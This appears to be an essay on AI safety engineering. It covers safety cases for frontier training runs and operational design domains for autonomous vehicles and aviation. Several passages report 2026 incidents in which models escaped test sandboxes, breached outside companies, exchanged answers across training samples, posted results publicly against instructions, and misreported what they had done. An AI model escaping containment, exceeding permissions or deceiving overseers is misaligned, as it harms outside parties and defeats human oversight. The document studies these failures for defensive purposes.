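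Step 2 is most likely to weaken as models turn into agents. An agent that both builds the web page and writes the email can see both, and can refuse on that basis. A careful criminal would still divide the work between two accounts, or ask a different model for each half. The company that runs the models may be better able than either model to notice this, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves consider it easier to find abuse by examining an account with hundreds of requests than by judging each request as it arrives. This deployment-side defence isn't available once a developer has published a model for anyone to run.

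Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that it sometimes makes sense to intervene at the model and sometimes at the system or its context, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. This partly changes the question from where one can determine whether something is safe, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor ask, to where one can usefully make it safer. Both views can be right, just as better brakes make most cars safer on most roads even though nobody can work out how safe the brakes are without knowing the car and the road.

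OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release its model GPT-6.1 Astra supports O'Keefe. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a Wall Street Journal report in which the company's head of safety systems explained that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, about what it had and hadn't done, and more readily pushed ahead with a task without asking the user's permission. The intended use stayed much the same while the model changed, so this case applies the freezing test in practice. An agent that exceeds its permission is worse in an office, a hospital or a bank, though how much worse depends on what it can access there.

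### Decisions taken before release

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) objects to leaving the safety case for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, until just before release. A developer might wait until then because safety depends on context, and the context is known by that point. In older industries, according to the paper, engineers begin a safety case at the start of development and keep it up to date until they retire the system. Much of the work on frontier AI uses the same term for an argument made after development, that the finished model is safe to release because tests found no dangerous capability or behaviour.

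They compare language models to aircraft engines. An engine is safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and firing birds into it before release is one of many checks on those decisions. For a language model, such decisions might include removing some material on biological weapons from the training data, or declining to build a more capable design whose reasoning nobody could follow. A safety case that begins with the release tests leaves out both of these decisions.

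The comparison is somewhat unfair to AI developers, because engine designers can calculate how a thicker blade affects the chance of surviving a bird strike, while the case for a learned component has to rest more on tests. But developers who rely heavily on tests have more reason to examine how those tests were run, which is also decided before release. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman (2026), in *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*, report that two OpenAI employees told executives the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during testing. According to the employees, the executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible to meet the release date, and added no protection.

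Some of those whom Feakins and colleagues criticise did consider development. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that Buhl and colleagues briefly discuss steps across a system's life, and Buhl and colleagues also want developers to explain why a system is safe enough "to develop or deploy". METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of company policies by a research group that tests AI models, found that the policies it examined set conditions for halting development as well as deployment. The remaining difference is in how much the policies require, and when. In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), models with "High" capability need sufficient safeguards before deployment, and only those with "Critical" capability, which could open up unprecedented routes to severe harm, also need them during development.

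### Models that act during training and testing

Such rules make sense if a model can do little harm before its release. The taxi's detector meets this condition because it only receives stored images while it trains. Language models stopped meeting it when developers began to train and test them as agents. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens behavior that earns a high score. When the tasks involve running code or using other tools, the model is already acting on real computers, and whether its actions stay contained depends on the sandbox, the closed environment the developer has built around it.

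A training run therefore has conditions of use, as a taxi ride does. Engineers can change how they train the model without changing the sandbox, or tighten the sandbox without changing the model. Under the freezing test, tightening the sandbox is ordinary deployment-side work, even though it takes place during development. If "deployment" meant only the period after release, the scheme would have no place for this work.

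In 2026 several companies found that they had made false assumptions about the conditions of their tests. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that in July, models in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation reached the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had wrongly assumed that the evaluation had no connection through which a model could affect anyone outside. A second assumption concerned supervision. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal use and on frontier reinforcement learning, which it considered the riskiest work, and hadn't monitored every training run or other use of models with tools.

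Anthropic's tests failed in a similar way. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (2026) refers to Claude, Anthropic's model, breaching three companies after it got out of testing. Frenkel and colleagues say Google and Meta have also disclosed such attacks, and none of the companies knew about them while they were happening. These developers had assumed that tests would stay inside their test environments and that somebody would notice if they didn't.

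OpenAI's September reports include a less obvious failure, in which models in separate training samples exchanged requests and answers, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report* (2026). No outside company was harmed, but the training assumed that each sample was independent. If models can share answers, a high score no longer shows that the model solved the problem, so a false assumption on the deployment side also makes the evidence about the model unreliable.

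Evidence that a safeguard works can stop being valid when the model changes, even if the safeguard stays the same. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. During an internal evaluation, the model published its results on a public code-sharing site, although its instructions were to post them only to the company's internal chat. OpenAI had assumed that the sandbox blocked outside access. Earlier models had run into the same limits and given up, which was consistent with a closed sandbox but equally consistent with one that had a gap no model had persisted long enough to find.

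A change to either the models or the environments could have prevented this incident. Earlier models stopped in the same sandbox, and a properly closed sandbox would have contained the new model. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that the company's trouble came from both very bad security and sloppy training that gave the models this tendency. He called it in some sense a problem specific to OpenAI. Disclosures by three other companies make that harder to accept, though OpenAI has had the most known incidents.

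After the long-running model's failures, OpenAI also changed both the model and its deployment. The company paused internal use, turned the failures into new evaluations, and trained the model to retain its instructions over long sessions. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a session and can pause it. After restoring limited access, OpenAI reported several weeks without serious circumvention of its safeguards. Because the changes were made together, it is unclear from this result which of them helped. The company came closer to isolating the effect of the safeguards when it replayed some earlier situations with them in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be of low severity. However, the set of situations was small, and a model may act differently from one replay to the next.

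By November, according to *Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI had concluded that it should depend more heavily on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is least sure of the model's alignment. Alignment and system-level controls matter more as the model gains wider access. The company therefore relies mainly on deployment-side measures during the phase people usually call development.

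### Safety cases for training runs

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) says these documents should ideally be safety cases. It calls safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of capability adds complexity that makes them hard to write as rigorously as in aviation or nuclear power.

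Eight days earlier, a model in training had gained limited access to the internet from an environment that OpenAI believed to be cut off from it. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026) that the company halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. OpenAI had announced stricter network isolation in August, so it had already recognised that a failure of isolation was dangerous and was working to prevent one.

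A case under the guidelines has to cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026) gives examples of each. For alignment training, developers should fix training tasks that reward cheating and track whether models recognise that they are being tested. For containment, they should attack their own sandboxes using checkpoints, which are saved intermediate versions of the models in training. This would address the mistake of trusting a sandbox because weaker models had stayed inside it. For monitoring, they should set up a system that catches as many harmful actions as possible and can pause a run automatically.

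Safety work on the model and safety work on its deployment depend closely on each other. For example, one guideline is that the automated graders that score a model's work in training shouldn't be given its step-by-step reasoning. Otherwise, training could reward reasoning that looks good to a grader, and the model might learn to leave out what a monitor would need to see. This restriction on training protects a safeguard that developers will rely on later.

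The guidelines also specify who reviews the argument. According to 卜淑情's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026), an article on the financial news site Wallstreetcn, another member of the team writes a dissenting report on weaknesses in the argument, and those responsible for the training have to respond. The argument then goes to a head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the argument, such as a new security flaw, a plan for pausing all affected runs takes effect. After a serious incident, OpenAI would publish its findings.

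The dissenting report is a sensible precaution against what Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety", in which a safety case only confirms what its writers had already decided. The proposal also answers part of their main criticism, because it requires an argument while developers can still change the training. But it covers only reinforcement learning, not the earlier training on large amounts of text or internal and external deployment. Feakins and colleagues object to separate cases for separate phases because decisions in one phase affect the others. The guidelines themselves contain an example. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (2026) mentions a requirement to trace every later use of a misaligned model, for instance to generate training data or grade other models, so that developers can undo the effects.

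Everyone with a veto works for the company whose run they would stop. Internal oversight bodies and auditors would have access to the safety case, but the guidelines are OpenAI's own, and it was still putting them into practice when it published them. By November it counted safety cases among the processes it had introduced. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report from 1 December, describes a broader proposal by the company's two leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman. Every developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models passed each set level of capability. At the first level, the criteria would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. Altman and Brockman leave open how anyone would enforce these limits and what part governments might play.

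## How the permitted conditions are specified

The taxi company's rough ODD doesn't specify which streets count, how many millimetres of rain an hour are heavy, or whether that threshold changes with the taxi's speed. Experts usually settle such questions by hand, early in the project. They choose parameters from a standard list, set a range for each, and add rules for the parameters that affect one another.

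### Lists of conditions

Later standards build on the British list in *Operational Design Domain (ODD) taxonomy for an automated driving system (ADS)* (Khastgir, 2020). It sorts conditions into scenery, which doesn't move; environmental conditions, such as weather; and dynamic elements, meaning the traffic and the vehicle itself. Each category is divided into narrower ones. For example, scenery includes the drivable area, which includes road types such as motorways, and these are divided into those with and without active traffic management. Many of the quantities have units, such as millimetres per hour for rain and lux for light.

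ISO drew on this list for its standard 34503. The British document has since become a guide to applying that standard, according to BSI's *Operational design domain implementation of BS ISO 34503 2023 guide* (2025). Lists for aviation have also begun to appear, such as BSI's *Future flight systems. Operational design domain taxonomy. Specification* (2025).

Under Khastgir's rules, anyone who names only a broad category in an ODD has to comply with everything under it. A company that lists only "motorways", for example, is also claiming motorways with active traffic management. A shorter ODD can therefore cover more conditions and be harder to support with evidence.

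A standard list also helps companies notice conditions they might otherwise overlook. The environmental headings in ISO (2023) include particulates, which would naturally cover smoke, so a company that goes through them has to decide whether its vehicles may drive through a fire scene like the one the Zoox robotaxi met. ASAM accepts, in the concept paper for its ODD format, that a list of attributes can never be exhaustive. It defines an ODD as complete when it places every attribute on the list either inside or outside the boundary.

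### Limits that depend on each other

Khastgir gives the example of a vehicle that may drive at up to 70 mph in dry weather but only 40 mph in rain. A range for speed and a separate range for rain can't express this, so the ODD also needs a rule that connects them. Suppose the taxi company's engineers, after measuring stopping distances and missed pedestrians, settle on these limits:

| Rainfall | Highest permitted speed |
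|---|---|
| Up to 2 mm per hour | 30 mph |
| Above 2 and up to 6 mm per hour | 20 mph |
| Above 6 mm per hour | The taxi doesn't operate |

ISO's format uses statements that include conditions, exclude them, or permit them conditionally. In that format, the company would include speeds up to 30 mph and rainfall up to 6 mm per hour, exclude anything above either limit, and add that speed may not exceed 20 mph when rainfall exceeds 2 mm per hour. A regulator can read and question these statements.

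A simulator needs the same rules in a form that a computer can process. ASAM (2025) released the first full version of OpenODD, a format for this purpose, in April 2025. Engineers can write the rules as a spreadsheet or as a YAML file (plain text with labelled values) and convert one into the other. Software can then check whether a recorded drive at 25 mph in 3 mm of rain broke the rules, or generate simulated drives just below and just above each limit. It can also look for contradictory rules, which people easily miss when an ODD has hundreds of entries.

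Even a limit in millimetres per hour is ambiguous without an averaging period. If 3 mm of rain falls in two minutes and the next 58 minutes are dry, the rainfall is 90 mm per hour averaged over the shower and 3 mm per hour averaged over the hour. The taxi may continue at 20 mph under the hourly figure but has to park under the two-minute figure. ISO's standard does not cover monitoring of the conditions, so the company should specify the averaging period in the ODD.

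### The domain as a region

If each parameter is an axis on a graph, the conditions at one moment are a point, and the ODD is the region of permitted points. If the company had set only a range for rain and a range for speed, the region would be a rectangle (or a box, with more parameters) containing every combination of values in those ranges. It would include the taxi driving at 30 mph in 6 mm of rain, which the table forbids.

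Suppose the company had lost the table and had only records from taxis that obeyed it. A common way to draw a region around recorded points is the convex hull, which on a flat graph has the shape of a rubber band stretched around pins. A hull has no dents or holes, because it includes every point on the straight line between any two of its points. If taxis had driven at 30 mph in 2 mm of rain and at 20 mph in 6 mm, the hull would include driving at 27 mph in 3 mm, even though no taxi in the records did this and the table forbids it.

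The same geometric problem can be more dangerous in aviation. For example, two records of encounters with another aircraft might each be made five seconds before the aircraft are closest, one with the other aircraft 1,000 feet above and one with it 1,000 feet below. The hull also includes the state halfway between these records, in which both aircraft are at the same altitude with five seconds to go, and so counts that state as normal operation.

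Engineers can exclude such gaps by joining several smaller convex shapes, but they have to know where the gaps are. They can see them on a plot when there are two parameters, but usually not when there are seven.

### Building a region from records

In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026) at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) present a method that builds the region of permitted conditions directly from recorded conditions. They argue that people can often write down the range of each parameter but find many of the relations between parameters almost impossible to specify in advance, for instance when these depend on the weather.

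Each recorded condition becomes an anchor point. Around each anchor the method places a local affinity, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how close a new condition is to that record. For a new condition x and the anchor xᵢ, it is

αᵢ(x) = exp(−½ Σₖ ((xₖ − xᵢₖ) / wᵢₖ)²)

where k runs over the parameters and wᵢₖ is the anchor's width for parameter k. The local affinity is 1 at the anchor itself, about 0.61 at a distance of one width and about 0.14 at two. The engineers first rescale the parameters to a common range, since otherwise the result would depend on whether they had recorded speed in miles or kilometres per hour.

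The data determine each anchor's width. It grows as the anchor's nearest neighbour gets closer, up to √(ln N) times the typical gap between neighbouring anchors, where N is the number of anchors. Isolated anchors have much smaller widths, so a single odd record can't bring a large area into the domain. As records accumulate, the gaps shrink and the domain fits more tightly around the records.

The method then combines the local affinities into one overall affinity:

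α(x) = 1 − ∏(1 − αᵢ(x))

If a condition has a local affinity of 0.6 to one record and 0.5 to another, and is far from all the rest, its overall affinity is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The same formula gives the probability that at least one of several independent events happens, but here the result measures how well the records surround the condition, not the probability that the condition is safe. Many weak contributions can add up to a high overall affinity. For example, ten records with a local affinity of 0.4 each give 0.994.

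Repeated records would distort the sum. A taxi that waits at the same red light every morning adds hundreds of nearly identical records but no new conditions. Christensen and colleagues therefore merge records that differ by less than the recording equipment can resolve. In a test with artificial duplicates, the region's overlap with the one built from clean data was 0.685 before merging and 0.936 after, where 1 is a perfect match.

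### Setting the threshold

A permission to operate needs a definite boundary, so the engineers have to choose the affinity at which a condition counts as inside. Christensen and colleagues use split-conformal calibration. The engineers first fix a false-exclusion budget, which is the share of conditions belonging to the domain that they are willing to reject, for example 10 percent.

Before building the region, they set aside some records at random, say 99. After building it, they calculate the affinity of each of these records, sort the results from lowest to highest, and use the tenth-lowest as the threshold. (In general, with n records set aside and a budget of ε, they use the result in position ε(n + 1), rounded down.) If the next record comes from the same source as the 99, its affinity is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so the chance that it falls below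 the threshold is at most 10 in 100.

This reasoning holds for a domain of any shape, but it requires at least 99 records for a budget of 1 percent and 999,999 for a budget of one in a million. It also assumes that future conditions will resemble past ones, which is not true when the company moves to a new city.

The budget applies to all records together, not to each kind of condition. If 5 percent of the taxi's records came from snow, the threshold could reject all of them and stay within a 10 percent budget. Rejections tend to fall on rare conditions because affinity is lowest where records are sparse. A company that wants to operate in snow would have to check the rejection rate for snow separately.

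Calibration also gives no guarantee against false inclusion, which is usually the more dangerous error. A region that accepted everything would meet any limit on false exclusions. Christensen and colleagues therefore let engineers supply points that they know to be outside the domain. They call these points out-of-distribution, but the method only requires that someone has ruled them out. It finds the forbidden point with the highest affinity, narrows the anchor that contributes most to that affinity, and repeats this until every forbidden point's affinity is below a set ceiling. The region may still include forbidden conditions that nobody supplied.

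### The collision-avoidance test

Christensen and colleagues tested the method on two experimental systems that advise pilots how to avoid another aircraft, one by climbing or descending and the other by turning. They built the vertical system's region from 622,110 recorded states and the horizontal system's from 385,925. Both systems already had a known ODD in the shape of a plain box. The vertical system's box covered relative altitudes within 3,000 feet, climb or descent rates of up to 3,000 feet per minute, times of 0 to 40 seconds until the aircraft are closest, and any of nine previous pieces of advice.

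They then generated a million test points for each system, half spread evenly over a slightly enlarged box and half scattered around recorded states. Precision, the share of accepted points that lie in the box, was above 0.99 for both systems. Accepting every test point would have given a precision of 0.789 for the vertical system and 0.738 for the horizontal one. Recall, the share of points in the box that the method accepts, was much lower. With a false-exclusion budget of 10 percent, it was 0.592 for the vertical system and 0.461 for the horizontal one.

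The method can reject half the box because its guarantee of rejecting at most 10 percent applies only to new records from the same source. Recall is measured over the whole box, and large parts of it contain no recorded states. Lowering the threshold almost to zero raises recall only to 0.633 and 0.655. The original thresholds were 0.9923 and 0.9861, so a condition with an affinity of 0.8, as in the example above, would have been outside both domains.

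The low recall may be the more useful result, because it shows the engineers where the experts' box includes conditions that no record comes near. For each of these, they can collect data, find another argument, or shrink the box. The high precision is unsurprising, because the records represent states inside the box and a region that stays close to them will seldom extend outside it. Since the box has no holes, this comparison also can't show whether the method would exclude holes.

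Christensen and colleagues made a hole in the data by declaring off limits all states in which the aircraft are within 300 feet of each other vertically and at most eight seconds from their closest point. They built the region from the remaining records, then checked how many held-out points from the forbidden area each method wrongly accepted. The convex hull accepted 54.7 percent of them and the DLR method 4.2 percent. When they also supplied the area's recorded points as forbidden, the DLR method's rate fell to 0.55 percent, but this required someone to have already decided that the area was forbidden.

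The hull is a weak competitor, and the method did less well against standard statistical techniques. On each of five artificial domains, with 1,000 anchors each, a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the data as a sum of a few bell-shaped clusters, ranked points inside the domain above points outside it slightly better than the method did. Christensen and colleagues, who don't claim higher accuracy, base their case on properties that an assessor would value, such as producing the same region whatever the order of the records and being able to enforce a ceiling at forbidden points.

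The hardest of the five domains had five parameters. With the threshold fixed at 0.5, the method accepted 86 percent of the points outside that domain, because so many weak contributions added up. With a calibrated threshold, it rejected at least 93.6 percent of outside points in tests that included this domain. Companies that use such a region would therefore have to treat the threshold as part of the ODD and recalibrate it whenever they change the records.

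### Where a system has operated and where it is safe

Christensen and colleagues state the method's main limit, which is that the region shows where operational data are dense, not where operation is safe. Suppose the taxis often pass a school at 30 mph just as lessons end, and no child has yet stepped into the road. The method includes this condition because there are many records of it. A wide, empty road at four in the morning on New Year's Day may be safe, but the method would exclude it for lack of records.

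A company could include only records of drives that went well, but it would then need a standard for "well" that detects near misses and drives that went well only by luck, and most of the safety argument would depend on that standard. Christensen and colleagues leave that argument to separate work, such as the analysis under ISO 21448 of hazards that arise without any malfunction. They also did not test what happens when operation differs from development or when some records are mislabelled. They offer the region as one piece of evidence in a safety case, alongside expert judgement.

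The result also depends on which parameters the engineers recorded and how they represented them. Leaving out a parameter makes the region too large. For example, a region defined only by rainfall and the taxi's speed would still include situations with a new delivery robot on the pavement, because the robot changes neither value. In the horizontal collision test, the method measured the direction of the other aircraft from −180 to 180 degrees and treated the two ends of the scale as far apart, although both mean directly behind. This error makes the region too small, which is safer than making it too large.

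For most projects it would be reasonable to let experts draw the boundary and use the records to question it. The disagreements then deserve a decision from someone who understands the system. (Christensen and colleagues also suggest using the affinity during operation, to give a warning before the system reaches the boundary.)

### From conditions to requirements for a component

However engineers define the region, they must turn it into requirements that developers can train and test a learned component against. AMLAS requires this step but gives only high-level guidance on how to do it. *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) works through the step for a car that uses a camera and a network that detects lane markings to stay in the middle of a motorway lane at 31 metres per second, about 70 mph.

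A conventional requirement might read that when lane markings are visible, the detector shall report their positions. For a learned component this is of little use, because it doesn't specify how often the detector may be wrong, by how much, or for how long. Shahbeigi and colleagues write each requirement with places for the conditions, the quantity measured, the limit, the number of frames over which it applies, the acceptable probability of failure and the confidence in that figure. They derive the requirements in stages:

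| Level | What it has to achieve |
|---|---|
| The car | Stay within the safe part of the road in all ODD conditions, with a probability of failure below one in 100 million per hour |
| Perception | Misjudge the car's sideways position by more than 0.66 metres for no more than 143 frames in a row |
| Lane detector | Keep missed and false markings within limits, including fewer than 94 consecutive frames without a detection |
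| Trained model | Accuracy of at least 0.889, recall above 0.910, precision above 0.995 |

The limits on consecutive bad frames matter because the car can cope with one bad frame but not a long run of them. The software uses earlier detections to fill gaps of up to 0.94 seconds. A model with a good average could still be dangerous if all its errors came on one stretch of road with worn paint.

The numbers lower in the table are less well supported. Shahbeigi and colleagues calculate that the model needs an accuracy of at least 0.973, assuming that an error in one frame makes errors in the following frames more likely. They then lower this minimum to 0.889, which raises the permitted error rate from 2.7 to 11.1 percent. They cite protections elsewhere in the car and test results, but do not show how they derived the new figure. They also require the mean squared error of detected lane positions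 to stay below 0.66 metres, to match the limit for perception. But mean squared error is measured in square metres, and a value of 0.66 would allow a typical error of about 0.81 metres, which exceeds the perception limit.

These faults don't discredit the approach, because readers can find them by following the paper's record of how each requirement follows from the one above it. If a developer had declared that 88.9 percent accuracy was enough without showing its reasoning, readers couldn't have known which assumption to challenge.

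The requirements for the trained model apply to only one set of conditions, which includes sunshine. To cover the rest, Shahbeigi and colleagues divide the operational design domain (ODD) into partial operational domains, such as one with sun and one with rain, and attach requirements to each. Engineers add partial domains by changing attributes that affect the model, then merge these domains until they cover the whole ODD. If an attribute doesn't affect the model, as is perhaps true of air temperature, they mark it as irrelevant instead of leaving it out without a record.

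Merging can bring back the problem with boxes. Suppose the team has requirements and tests for dry days, rainy days and dry nights. The merged list contains dry and rainy weather, day and night, so a reader could easily take it to cover rainy nights too. In Mallak and Maalouf's driving experiments, some pairs of changes did far more harm than either change alone, which is a good reason to rule out that reading. The team should keep a record of the combinations it has covered as well as the merged list.

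### From conditions to data

Engineers also have to show that their training and test data match the stated conditions, which requires labels in the same terms as the ODD. ASCS, a German association for vehicle simulation, publishes a set of labels for driving data with references to the matching clauses of Khastgir's list. Rain has two labels, one for whether it is raining and one for its intensity in millimetres per hour. The taxi company needs the intensity, because an image marked only "rain" could come from a drizzle or a cloudburst and so can't support a claim about driving in 2 to 6 mm per hour. If nobody measured the rain during filming, the company may have to estimate it afterwards or film again.

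With such labels, engineers can trace from a condition to the images that represent it, and from an image to the condition that justifies keeping it. Rabe describes a doctoral project with this aim at the Technical University of Ilmenau in *Bidirectional Traceability between Datasets and ODDs*. Rabe represents the ODD as a set of scenarios, each of which combines the vehicle's possible positions, speeds and paths with those of other road users and a description of the surroundings. Logical rules remove impossible combinations, such as a car crossing a motorway from the side. Rabe then links each remaining scenario to the data points that show it.

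Engineers can use this mapping to check whether every scenario has some data, whether it has enough, and whether the data are distributed without bias. Suppose the taxi company finds 12,000 images of pedestrians crossing on dry days, 40 images of pedestrians crossing on rainy nights, and 3,000 images from a motorway where its taxis never drive. It should film more crossings on rainy nights, and it can remove the motorway images from the dataset. They might still help the network learn, though, so the company would want to compare the network's performance with and without them.

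"Without bias" needs a definition before anyone can check it. If the training data match how often each condition occurs in the city, they will include few rainy nights. The taxi company deliberately recorded half its footage after dark because errors are more likely at night and it wanted enough examples to train on. A better rule might set the amount of data for each scenario by its risk and difficulty, and use the city's real frequencies to calculate how often the whole system will fail.

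The number of combinations is also a problem. Ten parameters with four ranges each give more than a million combinations, so collecting at least 100 images for each would take over 100 million images. Engineers can reduce the number by removing impossible combinations and ignoring attributes that don't affect the component. But they have to decide which attributes those are, and they can get this wrong, as with the snow behind the bears. Rabe has yet to test the approach on the public driving datasets chosen for it, and Shahbeigi and colleagues leave dataset requirements to later work.

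## How a system detects that it has left its conditions

While it drives, the taxi needs answers to two separate questions. If the stated conditions no longer hold, it is out of domain. If its camera images are unlike the ones its detector learned from, it is out of distribution. Either can happen without the other:

| | Input resembles the training data | Input doesn't resemble the training data |
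|---|---|---|
| **Stated conditions hold** | A pedestrian on a crossing on a dry evening | A road sign so rare that only a few training images show it |
| **Stated conditions don't hold** | A suburb outside the permitted area, with streets like those inside it | A cloudburst, which the company hardly ever filmed |

The taxi can use its satellite position and a map to detect that it has entered the excluded suburb, but no analysis of its images would detect this, because they look normal. The rare sign is detectable from the images but not from the position and map. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, a survey from the University of York, treats out-of-distribution detection as the way to notice when a system leaves its ODD. That method can detect only some departures, since it would miss the taxi's entry into the suburb.

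The survey also describes a failure that neither question would reveal. Engineers choose the training settings that give the best overall score, but the resulting network cannot recognise one particular sign. It gets that sign wrong even when the conditions hold and the image looks familiar.

Unfamiliar inputs can also be harmless. The survey gives the example of a robot that learned to avoid obstacles in buildings with white ceilings and then enters one with black ceilings. Ceiling colour is irrelevant to the task, but networks often become very uncertain in such a building. An alarm would correctly indicate that the data are unfamiliar, but it would not help the operator.

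### Categories of data in aviation

*Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) divides these cases more finely. It defines categories of data for guidance that two aviation standards groups were preparing. Its example is a learned component used during take-off. The component's ODD allows speeds from Mach 0 to Mach 0.4 (Mach 1 is the speed of sound) and altitudes from 1,300 feet below sea level to 15,000 feet above it. The engineers have too few records of take-offs below sea level, so they give the model inside the component a smaller ODD, with altitudes starting at 0 feet.

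| Category | Meaning | Example for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Inside the ODD, away from its limits | Mach 0.225 at 14,000 feet |
| Edge case | One parameter is at its limit | Mach 0.1 at 0 feet |
| Feasible corner case | Several parameters are at their limits, in a combination that can occur | Mach 0 at 0 feet |
| Infeasible corner case | Several parameters are at their limits, in a combination that can't occur | Mach 0 at 15,000 feet, where there are no runways |
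| Outlier | Outside the ODD | Mach 0.4 at 1,300 feet below sea level |
| Inlier | Wrong data that a processing error has moved inside the ODD | Mach 0.35 at 20,000 feet, recorded as 2,000 feet |
| Novelty | Inside the ODD as written, but a missing parameter should have excluded it | Mach 0.3 at 14,000 feet in unusually warm air |

An input's category depends on whether it is judged against the operational design domain (ODD) of the model or of the component. For example, Mach 0.1 at 0 feet is an edge case for the model but nominal for the component, whose ODD extends below sea level. Outliers sometimes show that the ODD is wrong. Heavy cargo aircraft often exceed Mach 0.4 during take-off, so if the component was meant for them too, the engineers missed a requirement and should raise the ODD's Mach limit.

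A monitor can find edge cases and outliers by comparing each parameter with its limits. Inliers are harder to find because a misrecorded altitude of 2,000 feet looks the same as a correct one, so detecting the error requires a second, independent source. Novelty data may escape monitoring entirely. Kaakai and colleagues reason that if a monitor could detect the difference, engineers would have made it a parameter of the ODD, and the data would no longer count as novelty.

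In their example, the ODD ignores air temperature. Sound travels faster in warm air, so the same airspeed gives a lower Mach number, and the model responds as if the aircraft were flying at Mach 0.225 instead of 0.3. Temperature alone would produce a gap that large only in air well above 100°C, so the figures merely illustrate the mechanism. If the model receives only altitude and Mach number, a monitor watching those inputs cannot detect the temperature change, though a check on the model's output might still catch an absurd response. This reasoning is too pessimistic for cameras, because a new kind of delivery robot changes the pixels even if nobody listed delivery robots in the ODD, and a capable monitor could use that information.

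### Does a domain in human terms fit a neural network?

Rain, night and altitude are categories people chose. In *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, a position paper for the 2024 SAFECOMP conference on computer safety, Ryan and McDermid argue that these categories don't describe the domain a neural network responds to.

They argue that stated conditions work for ordinary machines for two reasons. Engineers can build a part to work within a temperature range, and a simple sensor can detect when the temperature leaves that range. The human operator also understands the conditions roughly as the designers did, and can step in. An autonomous system with a learned component has neither advantage. The network receives arrays of numbers, and the arrays it handles well needn't match any category a person would name. In one of their examples, an object detector labels street art on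 a building as a bus. More detailed operational design domains (ODDs), more edge cases and more training data would close a few gaps, at considerable cost, and might leave engineers falsely confident.

Ryan and McDermid propose using the human description to build the network and then probing the network to find where it works. Engineers would add safeguards for the gaps that matter, and retrain only if a gap is dangerous and nothing else would cover it better. Retraining may move the gaps, so engineers would have to repeat some of these steps each time. Ryan and McDermid say they are unsure how feasible any of this is.

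The bad-weather experiment by Mahin and colleagues partly supports them, because the detectors coped far better with fog, which is hard for human drivers, than with night. Engineers relying on their own driving experience could easily have picked the wrong restriction. But fog and night are human categories, and performance differed greatly between them, so a description in human terms can predict how a network performs, provided somebody measures its performance in the conditions described.

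The objection is also weaker for networks with few inputs. The collision-avoidance ODD that Werner discusses sets limits on the six numbers that the network receives, so the limits apply directly to the network's input, although the network may still fail in small pockets within them. Engineers who probe a camera network would have to translate what they learn into terms that a sensor can measure and a regulator can write into a permit. Ryan and McDermid themselves call this translation a substantial challenge.

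Companies would need an ODD even if the objection were entirely right, because an ODD also covers matters unrelated to the network, such as stopping distance on a wet road. But the objection does rule out concluding that the network will perform as it did in the tests just because every stated condition holds. To check whether it will, a system needs a monitor that examines the network's own inputs.

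### Monitoring what sensors can measure

The stated conditions are easier to monitor, at least when they are numbers. Torens, Gupta and colleagues at DLR and Clausthal University of Technology turn an ODD into a monitor semi-automatically in *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*. They use RTLola, a formal language for checking streams of data in real time.

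One of their two cases is a drone that uses a camera to detect people on a landing pad. The learned detector's ODD allows altitudes of 20 to 50 metres, speeds up to 10 metres per second, and pitch and roll of at most 10 degrees either way. The training images came from flights within these limits. People would look too small in the image above 50 metres and too large below 20 metres.

The translation has four steps:

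1. An engineer enters the limits in a graphical tool, which exports them as a structured text file. The engineer can add warning limits inside the real ones, for example at 25 and 45 metres.
2. A program turns each parameter into an RTLola input and each limit into a trigger, a condition that raises an alarm when it becomes true.
3. The engineer matches each parameter by hand to the name it has in the aircraft's log. "Altitude" in the ODD is "alt" in the drone's log.
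4. Someone corrects the units and reference points. The ODD gives altitude in metres above the ground, while the log gives it in millimetres above sea level.

In the published output, the limits of 20 and 50 metres have become 200 and 230, which implies ground 180 metres above sea level. If the drone took off from a hill and nobody changed the offset, the monitor would enforce the wrong range even if it worked as specified. The choice of log also matters, because one of the two files that Torens and colleagues name for the drone holds attitude setpoints, the tilt that the autopilot commanded, which can differ from the drone's actual tilt in a gust.

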